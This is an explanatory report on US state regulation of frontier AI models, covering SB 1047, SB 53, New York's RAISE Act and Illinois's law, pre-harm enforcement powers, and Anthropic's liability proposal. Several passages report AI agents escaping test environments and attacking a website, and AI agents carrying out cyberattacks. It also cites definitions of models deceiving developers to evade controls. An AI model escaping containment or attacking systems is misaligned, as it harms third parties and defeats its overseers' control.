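# State AI regulators in the United States and enforcement before harm occurs

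## What it means to enforce a safety rule before harm occurs

Several US states have passed or proposed laws that put the developers of the most capable AI models under public supervision. The main dispute over these laws is whether a state may punish or stop an AI developer before anyone has been hurt. American law already allows this in many other areas. For example, a driver who runs a red light at an empty intersection still owes a fine. AI is a harder case, partly because the experts who would have to write the rules do not yet agree on how to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

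Pre-harm enforcement means that a public authority can impose penalties, issue orders or refuse permission before any injury or damage occurs. The alternative is post-harm liability, legal responsibility for damage that has already occurred, which gives companies a reason to take care in advance because they may have to pay. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to hold it responsible for cyberattacks that its AI agents had carried out, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That lawsuit is an example of post-harm liability because it followed the attacks. Fining a company for skipping a safety test it had promised to run, even though no attack had occurred, would be pre-harm enforcement.

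### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on this subject apply only to frontier models. The states define these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later rounds of training on the same model. The threshold is a proxy for capability, which is much harder to define in a statute. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, traces the threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The European Union's threshold for its strictest duties is one-tenth as high. The state laws place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

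Few companies train models this large. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, names six members that have a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI also trains models of this size. The number of models above the threshold is less certain. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number was probably higher. The count includes no models from Anthropic or Google, and the state laws don't require transparency reports to disclose how much computing was used in training, so outsiders have to estimate it. A legal briefing on the Illinois law (Mondaq, 2026) cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

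The laws also set a high threshold for the danger they address. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define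 the risk in nearly the same words.

Much of what worries people about AI falls outside the definition. It does not cover biased hiring software or a chatbot that harms one teenager. A thousand separate frauds that total a billion dollars would not count, because the losses have to come from one incident. A model's weapons advice would not count either if substantially the same information were available from a public source.

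### Eight powers

"Pre-harm enforcement" sounds like a single thing, but it covers at least eight powers. In rough order of strength, from the one that leaves most to the developer to the one that leaves least, they are:

1. Requiring publication. A food company must print the ingredients on the packet.
2. Punishing false statements. A used-car dealer who winds back an odometer breaks the law even if the car runs perfectly.
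3. Requiring incident reports. A doctor who diagnoses measles must tell the health department, which can then act before the disease spreads.
4. Setting standards. A building code fixes how many exits a theater needs, whatever the owner thinks sufficient.
5. Requiring audits. A company on the stock exchange must have outside accountants check its books every year, whether or not anyone suspects fraud.
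6. Seeking a court injunction. A judge orders a builder to stop digging beside a neighbor's wall while the wall is still standing.
7. Requiring approval before release. A restaurant cannot open until the health department grants a permit.
8. Ordering an emergency shutdown. A fire marshal clears an overcrowded nightclub on the spot, and the owner argues about it afterward.

The order is only rough, because the details of a power can matter more than its kind. A demanding audit may constrain a developer more than an approval that officials grant as a formality. The size of the penalty also matters. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that could face it.

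The existing laws also require large developers in all three states to follow their own safety frameworks, a requirement that does not fit neatly on the list. In California and New York, a breach of the framework is punishable in itself, so the state enforces a rule that the company wrote. This goes further than a ban on lying, because a developer that openly announced it was ignoring its framework would still be in violation. But it is much weaker than a state standard, because the developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

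Incident reporting rules mostly apply after harm has occurred. The state laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds of event in that definition involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's website without hurting anyone might therefore go unreported. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this in 2026, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a push by advocates of tighter regulation to lower the reporting threshold.

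Many who say they oppose enforcement before harm oppose only the later powers on this list. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which requires publication, incident reports and a yearly outside audit, and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country," according to Mondaq. Anthropic proposed its own disclosure scheme to legislators. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. His argument is against detailed state standards and doesn't apply to the first three powers. Others, such as the Trump administration, object to nearly all the powers, at least when states hold them. The administration wants a federal law that would displace state AI laws, including existing ones.

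California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has moved toward much stronger enforcement before harm occurs in two years. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and given the attorney general access to the unredacted results, according to the bill digest on LegiPlex. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure. In November 2026, after the escapes from test environments, he released recommendations under which the state itself would set baseline standards, require independent testing and order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

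Press coverage calls the last of these a "kill switch," a term that covers both a developer's duty to be able to shut its model down and state officials' power to order a shutdown. SB 1047 would have imposed only the duty, while the 2026 recommendations include both. CSIS, whose analysis ran through June 2026, concluded that the kill switch had lost support, since none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. That conclusion was reasonable in June but out of date by November. The recommendations are not binding, and California has no authority today to shut a model down in this way, according to an Anadolu Agency report in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

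### Who holds the powers

A state can give these powers to its attorney general, to an existing department, or to a new commission. An attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and works through the courts. SB 53 allows penalties only through a civil suit brought by the attorney general. Illinois has the same arrangement, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A state that relies on its attorney general doesn't have to staff a new office, but attorneys general usually act after somebody has broken a rule.

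Existing departments do the day-to-day work. In California and Illinois, incident reports go to the state emergency management agencies, which usually handle fires, floods and earthquakes. New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The one kind of penalty that office can impose itself, after notice and a hearing, is $1,000 a day on a large developer that fails to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts.

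No state has yet set up a new commission for frontier AI, though Californians have proposed one more than once. One ballot proposal would create an AI Safety Commission. An earlier draft of a California bill, SB 813, would have created a commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for auditors to apply, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 813*. The version that became law in September 2026 instead puts the Government Operations Agency in charge of a voluntary scheme, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor. Under that scheme, the state recognizes independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems. A commission is attractive because it could hire specialists and work only on AI, but it would have to compete for those specialists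 with the companies it supervised.

What these bodies can do depends heavily on whether they may write rules. A statute is a law that the legislature passes and the governor signs, and changing it takes another bill. Rulemaking is an agency's power to issue binding regulations, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments, and an agency has it only if a statute grants it. The only rulemaking power that California's SB 53 grants is to the Office of Emergency Services, which may designate federal rules that developers can follow in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. The Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model every year but can only recommend changes, so if the 10^26 threshold becomes outdated, the legislature has to change it.

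The New York office can issue regulations to implement the RAISE Act, and these may include additional reporting or publication requirements, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York could therefore demand new information from developers without new legislation, while California would need a bill. But a regulation cannot go beyond its statute, so if the New York office used a power over reporting and publication to start approving models before release, a court challenge would have a good chance of success.

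### Why the states acted

States took this on largely because Congress did not. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but it passed no comprehensive law of its own. In the spring of 2026, White House officials discussed making developers prove a model safe before release, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS notes that the executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access.

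California also has an obvious reason to regulate AI, since many of the leading companies are based there. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* made that point in 2025 and described state efforts as having taken on outsized significance. State laws can also affect companies based elsewhere. New York's act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, and few large developers could give up the New York market. How far the federal government can override such laws, known as preemption, remains in dispute.

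By December 2026, states had enacted the milder powers on the list, the strongest of which was the yearly audit in Illinois. No state had enacted a law requiring approval before release or allowing emergency shutdown orders.

| Year | Proposal or law | Public body | Most far-reaching pre-harm provision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | California SB 1047 | Proposed Board of Frontier Models (earlier drafts had a Frontier Model Division); attorney general | Yearly outside audit; developer must be able to shut a model down | Dead after the governor's veto in September 2024 |
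| 2025 | California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Penalties for false statements, missing reports or breach of the developer's own framework | In force |
| 2025, final text 2026 | New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | No operating in the state without a disclosure statement on file | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency; attorney general | Yearly independent audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits start in 2028 |
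| 2026 | California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | None compulsory; voluntary assessment by IVOs | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| 2026 | California's November recommendations | State officials, with the Office of Emergency Services investigating after each order | Emergency shutdown order | Needs legislation; lawmakers return December 7 |

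## California's SB 1047 and its proposed Frontier Model Division

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature amended the bill ten times before passing it that August, according to LegiPlex. The amendments changed the standard that developers would have to meet, the public body that would supervise them, and the conditions under which the state could fine them. Claims about what SB 1047 would have done therefore need to specify the version by date.

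### Which models the bill covered

The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with less computing power if they were likely to perform about as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. By June, the bill had dropped the performance test and covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. That figure excluded salaries, so the full cost of developing such a model would have been higher.

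These conditions excluded nearly everyone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on June 18, estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the computing power the definition required. The bill targeted the next generation of models. From 2027 a state body could adjust the computing threshold by regulation, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

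The bill called the danger "critical harm." The term resembled "catastrophic risk" in the later state laws, but its definition included mass casualties without specifying a number, and its damage threshold was $500 million, half the amount in the later laws. The definition also covered other harms of comparable severity.

### What developers had to do

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text sent to the governor, imposed its first duties on developers before they trained a model. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, which later laws call a safety framework. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version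 on request.

Before releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, put safeguards in place, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Earlier versions of the bill had required developers to "refrain" from a dangerous release, but committee staff worried that the word might only oblige a company to try to avoid one, and replaced it with a prohibition.

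The bill's full-shutdown provision required a developer to be able to stop training a model and stop running every copy it controlled. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download feared that they would have to build in a switch that worked on other people's computers. The June amendments ruled that out by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control. Cloud companies also had to be able to cut off a customer who was training or running a model on their machines. Each developer decided when to use the shutdown and had to describe those conditions in its own protocol.

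The bill required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a certification of compliance each year. The certification had to cover the harms the model might cause, the test results, and the risk that the company's protocol would prove insufficient even if followed. Until August, the bill made a false certification perjury. The first certification was due within 30 days after the model's release, so the state would have had the protocol before training began but might not have seen the test results until the model was already public.

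The bill would also have given developers 72 hours to report any safety incident. In the enrolled text, incidents included a model acting on its own or a serious failure of the controls on it. The event had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. This threshold is much lower than the one in SB 53, and it would probably have covered the 2026 escapes from test environments.

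### Reasonable assurance

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) says that the March version of the bill required a developer to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model would have a hazardous capability. A developer that could do so certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. The April version made this step optional and renamed it a limited duty exemption.

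The California Chamber of Commerce called the arrangement a catch-22 because a developer can't know what a model can do before training it. The Chamber was right about the timing, but it also argued that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models altogether, which doesn't follow from the text. A developer that could not claim the exemption could still train its model if it met the full set of duties and no unreasonable risk remained. The committee's June amendments removed the exemption, so every covered developer had to do the risk assessments.

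The June version required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also had to identify tests sufficient to provide that assurance. The bill defined the phrase only as not meaning full certainty or practical certainty. The requirement was demanding because even a careful developer could not have complied if nobody had yet invented a test good enough to support the assurance.

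### The Frontier Model Division

In the spring versions of the bill, the Frontier Model Division was part of the Department of Technology, which runs the state government's own computer systems. The division would have received each developer's protocol, certifications and incident reports, and published summaries of the certifications and anonymized incident reports. It would also have advised the attorney general on possible violations and set up an optional scheme for accrediting outside auditors.

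The Frontier Model Division's strongest power in the April version of the bill was to issue guidance, which included standards, best practices and more specific requirements under the developers' duties. The April text required developers without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance," including the Division's own, so a small office in the Department of Technology could in effect have written binding safety standards for them. The June amendments required developers only to consider the guidance.

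The same amendments gave the Division the new jobs of updating the computing threshold by regulation and accrediting the auditors that developers would have to hire. Committee staff recognized that the Division would now decide both who came under the law and who checked compliance, so they moved it into the Government Operations Agency, the department's parent body, and put it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript.

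Fees on developers, including a certification filing fee, would have funded the Division. The fees could not have exceeded the Division's reasonable costs, and they would have gone into a special fund that the Division could spend only after the legislature appropriated the money. A legislature that disliked the Division's work could therefore have cut off this funding without repealing the law.

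In the March, April and June versions of the bill, the Division could not approve or refuse a release, fine a company, order a test or shut down a model. Only the attorney general could go to court. The Division would advise on which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could then order. Newsom returned to this idea in another form in 2026.

The June version came close to pre-market approval by another route. From January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited private auditor before releasing a model. An auditor could have blocked a release by withholding the certificate, and the Division would have chosen which auditors could issue one. The committee wrote that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime," which was strictly correct because no official would have signed the certificate. The enrolled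 bill has no such certificate. It would have required a yearly audit from 2026 and made the developer publish a redacted version of the report, but a bad report would not by itself have stopped a release.

### The August amendments

On August 15, 2024, with the bill close to a vote in the full Assembly, Wiener announced changes that some observers thought weakened it but improved its chances of passing, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* goes through the changes one by one. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, so he had reason to present them favorably.

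Amendments to the bill removed the Division because companies and others had complained of excessive overhead. The Government Operations Agency would take over three of its tasks: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors, which would become binding. Developers would send their protocols, certifications and incident reports to the attorney general. The amendments also removed the threat of perjury, though existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still apply.

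The Board of Frontier Models remained in the bill and grew from five members to nine. The governor would appoint five: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint two more members. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, so the industry seat was very unlikely to go to anyone at a leading AI developer. The board's main power was that the agency's regulations and guidance could not take effect without its approval. It had no say over individual models.

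SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026 but gave the agency until January 2027 to issue the rules auditors would follow, so the first audits might have taken place without any rules.

"Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout the bill. Calvin defined it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, and noted that it is the most common standard in existing injury law. The change shifted the focus from the model to the developer's conduct. A company that ran the best available tests and found nothing could meet the new standard even if those tests were poor. A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies. That last comparison might have helped a careless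 developer if similar companies were also careless, although the bill made none of these factors conclusive.

California law already made people liable for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. The amended bill added a duty of care that applied before any injury occurred and gave a public official the power to enforce it. Section 22606 set the limits of that power.

That section allows the attorney general to sue over any violation, but a developer would owe a civil penalty only for one that "causes death or bodily harm to another human," that damages or steals property, or that "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety." Calvin wrote that this limit was meant to address concerns about "premature enforcement." Anthropic, which had proposed relying on liability after harm, was among the companies pressing for such a change.

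| What a court could impose | April 2024 text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on a developer for breaking its safety duties | For any violation; up to 10 percent of the model's development cost excluding labor, 30 percent for repeat violations | Only after harm or for an imminent risk; up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations |
| Injunction | Only in response to harm or an imminent risk | No special condition; the ordinary California test applies |
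| Shutdown or deletion of a model | Listed among the remedies | Not listed, though the court could grant "any other relief" it thought appropriate |

Suppose that a developer promised in its protocol to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, skipped the test, and released the model anyway, but nobody misused it. Under the April text, the developer could have been fined up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding salaries. Under the enrolled text, it could have been fined only if the attorney general persuaded a court that the violation was itself an imminent risk. That would have been hard to prove, because the best evidence would have come from the skipped test.

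Enforcement before harm remained possible after the amendment. The enrolled text lists injunctions without requiring harm, and it allows fines for imminent risks as well as for injuries. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, carried an account credited to the news site TechCrunch in which the attorney general could now seek an injunction only "after an event," but the enrolled text has no such limit. Calvin explained that California courts grant injunctions against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called high but reachable. The August text was arguably looser on injunctions than the April text.

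The bill also kept some fines that did not require harm. The attorney general could seek them from cloud companies that failed to check their customers' identities, auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings, and developers that retaliated against whistleblowers. An auditor could therefore have been fined for lying about a safety failure even when the developer was not fined for the failure itself.

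### Supporters and opponents

Besides Calvin's organization, the co-sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, and Economic Security California Action. The committee's list of supporters included the state council of the Service Employees International Union, AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research, and several small AI companies. Supporters mainly argued that a few companies were about to build systems with dangerous abilities, and that the bill required little more of those companies than they had already voluntarily promised to do. The committee agreed, and quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it would support the bill if legislators amended it.

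The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations against SB 1047. In its letter, the Chamber called the requirements vague and possibly infeasible, and objected to regulating the technology itself when the danger lay in particular uses of it. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies because it treated models built on top of existing ones more leniently than models trained from scratch. That was a fair worry about the early versions, but the $100 million condition later exempted most newcomers.

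Two other objections are harder to dismiss. The technology news site Maginative reported that critics doubted the Division would have the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology. Abolishing the Division made this problem worse, if anything, because the bill gave its rule-writing to a general administrative agency and put the specialists on a board that approved the rules. Critics also feared that developers would stop publishing open models if they were held liable for other people's changes. The August amendments limited this liability to cases where the original model had materially enabled the harm, and they exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. But the original developer's protocol still had to address the risk that others would modify the model or remove its safeguards, which a developer can do little about once the model is on other people's computers.

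The bill kept its majority despite all of this. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1. The Assembly approved the final version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill selected models by their cost and size rather than their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security."

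The bill's text partly supports Newsom's objection. The bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train, and no agency could have extended it to do so. Legislators had removed the April version's performance test, which would have covered some cheaper models, though probably not narrow ones built for a task such as designing proteins. But the bill used size only to determine which developers had to carry out the assessments. What they then had to do, and whether they could release the model, depended on the risk. The objection is also somewhat inconsistent with Newsom's decision a year later to sign SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

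Newsom also complained that the bill did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and instead applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument. The duties did attach to the model regardless of what customers did with it, but the setting is a poor guide to the danger of the harms the bill covered. A person who wants help with a pathogen can ask the same general-purpose chatbot that other people use for recipes. Looking at the setting makes more sense for risks such as biased hiring or faulty medical advice, which SB 1047 did not address.

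Newsom's third complaint was that the bill lacked a basis in evidence about how AI systems were developing and might not keep pace with them. Several of the bill's provisions weaken this complaint. The bill required the Government Operations Agency to reissue its guidance every year and to revise the computing threshold annually, based on the scientific literature and on which models had turned out to be dangerous. It also required the state's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with the guidance of the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Newsom praised the work of this federal body, which was then developing guidance on AI risks. His complaint was stronger if he meant that the science of testing was immature, because the bill required developers to evaluate catastrophic risk with reasonable care but left them to work out how.

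Newsom overstated the role of the Board of Frontier Models when he said it would "oversee the development of these models." By then, the board's job was to approve regulations and guidance.

In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said the veto forfeited the country's most promising opportunity to put guardrails around AI development. Yet Newsom also supported acting before harm occurs. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action," he wrote, and he called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. By that standard, the enrolled bill had a weakness he did not mention. A developer could ignore its own safety protocol without a fine as long as nobody got hurt and no danger was imminent. SB 53 allows a fine in that situation, though a much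 smaller one than SB 1047 had once proposed.

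## Anthropic's 2024 proposal to rely on liability after harm

Many of the August changes to SB 1047 came from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. In a July 23 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators rewrote its enforcement provisions. The company accepted that AI might soon help someone cause a catastrophe and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. But it wanted the state to hold developers responsible for catastrophes that happened, and to give up most of its power to decide in advance how developers should prevent them.

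### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic mainly argued that nobody knew the best practices yet. It cited its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first in the industry and less than a year old. Company leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months on it, yet the first product launch under the policy exposed many ambiguities. In Anthropic's view, a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily do worse, and companies would have to keep following its bad rules until it changed them. Anthropic also worried that the Frontier Model Division's mandate was so broad that its decisions might depend on its political agenda.

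Liability would instead rely on the developer's own knowledge. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of, and it can change its precautions as soon as it learns something new. Anthropic added that the approach should appeal to people who doubted catastrophic risk, since they could decline to guard against it "at their own peril." This argument is weak because most of the harm would fall on other people.

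After a catastrophe, a court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its safety framework. The developer would share liability if the framework fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if a terrorist had also contributed. Courts don't hold a laptop maker responsible when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic argued that AI is different because a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

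The proposal kept pre-harm enforcement in three situations:

- A developer fails to develop, publish or implement a safety framework, the content of which is up to the developer.
- A developer makes materially false statements about its framework.
- There is an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

Elsewhere in the letter Anthropic described this as enforcing only "honesty and transparency," but a duty to implement a framework goes beyond honesty. On this point Anthropic's proposal was stricter than the enrolled bill, which allowed no fine for ignoring a framework unless there was harm or an imminent risk.

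On August 21, after the amendments, Amodei sent a second letter, addressed to Governor Newsom (Anthropic, 2024). He judged the bill to be about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though he wasn't certain. One of his two main remaining objections was that the Government Operations Agency could issue binding requirements for auditors, who would then judge whether developers had met every duty in the bill, including reasonable care. State officials might impose their own view of good practice through the auditors, even though their guidance to developers was not binding. Amodei thought this probably wouldn't happen, but that the text was ambiguous. His other main objection was that the attorney general could seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. He also repeated complaints about the 72-hour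 deadline for reporting incidents, the identity checks on cloud customers, and whistleblower protections that he considered too broad.

In the August letter, Amodei expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years. He thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had better established practices. Serious misuse could therefore become possible before anyone knew enough to write the rules. Amodei recognized this dilemma and proposed adaptable regulation, in which the state shapes developers' incentives or requires them to have a safety process without dictating its content. The plan depends on whether liability works for harms this large.

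### Shavell's four factors

Economists had been studying the choice between liability and regulation for decades. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that determine which works better: whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, and that society should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

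His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), turns most of this into a formal model. A firm spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The socially optimal level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the firm has assets of *y*, and the probability that a victim sues is *q*, so the firm minimizes *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The firm therefore takes too little care if it can't pay in full or might escape a lawsuit.

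In the model, regulation fails in a different way because the regulator can't see how dangerous each firm is. It sets one standard based on the average, which is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones. Regulation does better than liability if firms are similar enough, or if *q* or *y* is low enough.

Anthropic's case is strongest on knowledge, since developers know more than state officials about their own models. Shavell's model even understates the problem, because he assumed that everyone knows how much a given precaution reduces the probability of an accident, and Anthropic complained that nobody did. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and if they pose similar risks, a uniform standard would fit them better than it would fit an industry with thousands of varied firms. Governments may also know things that companies don't, especially about weapons.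 Shavell extended his model to cover a regulator with private information about the danger, and in that version regulation can correct for firms that underestimate it. Amodei partly conceded this point in his August letter, when he suggested that California draw on federal expertise in national security.

It is harder to say which system costs less to run. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* points out that lawsuits may be cheaper for very unlikely events, since writing and enforcing regulations costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. But supervising fewer than ten companies would cost very little compared with a billion-dollar disaster.

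### When the developer cannot pay

The most serious difficulty for Anthropic's proposal is that the injurer may be unable to pay, which legal scholars call the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person has no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose.

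The following example, which uses invented numbers, applies this to AI. An AI developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent yearly risk of causing $500 billion of harm, for which a court would certainly hold it liable. The developer could adopt either of two precautions, each costing $3 billion a year.

| | Effective precaution | Ineffective precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the disaster | Falls from 1% to 0.2% | Falls from 1% to 0.9% |
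| Expected harm avoided each year | 0.8% of $500 billion = $4 billion | 0.1% of $500 billion = $0.5 billion |
| Expected liability avoided each year | 0.8% of $100 billion = $0.8 billion | 0.1% of $100 billion = $0.1 billion |
| Net benefit to society | Gain of $1 billion | Loss of $2.5 billion |
| Net benefit to the developer | Loss of $2.2 billion | Loss of $2.9 billion |

The effective precaution benefits society, but liability alone gives the developer no reason to adopt it. Avoiding liability would save the developer enough to cover the precaution's cost only if the developer were worth at least $375 billion. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are worth far more, so the threat of a lawsuit should influence them more than it influences a startup with an equally dangerous model.

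The table assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Anthropic proposed something closer to negligence, under which a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. Shavell showed that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence because taking care removes the liability completely. If reasonable care includes the effective precaution, adopting it saves the developer its whole expected liability of $1 billion a year (1 percent of $100 billion), which is still only a third of the precaution's cost.

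The ineffective precaution illustrates Anthropic's fear. A regulator that made it compulsory would waste $2.5 billion a year and might believe it had made the public safer. To be worth $3 billion, a precaution has to reduce the yearly chance of this disaster by at least 0.6 percentage points, and in 2024 nobody, including developers, could measure the effect of a safety practice anywhere near that precisely. But a developer can drop a useless measure more quickly than a state can repeal a rule. Regulation may therefore require worthless precautions because officials can't tell which ones work, though under liability developers leave out worthwhile precautions that cost them too much.

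### What the critics say

Critics of relying on liability also object that some harms are irreversible. Anthropic's proposal was meant to prevent disasters by deterring carelessness, so the better argument against it is that a penalty nobody can collect doesn't deter, rather than that a lawsuit comes too late for the victims. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favors liability, concedes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt the developer or leave no functioning legal system to enforce the judgment. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a related argument about a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that frontier AI risks include permanent loss of control over the future, so the government should be able to take a model down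 first and argue about it later.

Another obstacle is proving who caused the harm, which corresponds to *q* in Shavell's model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that negligence may be hard to prove when an AI agent acts on its own, because the developer can say it could not have foreseen the harm. If a user jailbroke the model, or tricked it into ignoring its safeguards, the developer can also argue that the user's act broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow that defense only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that developers could not benefit from weak safeguards.

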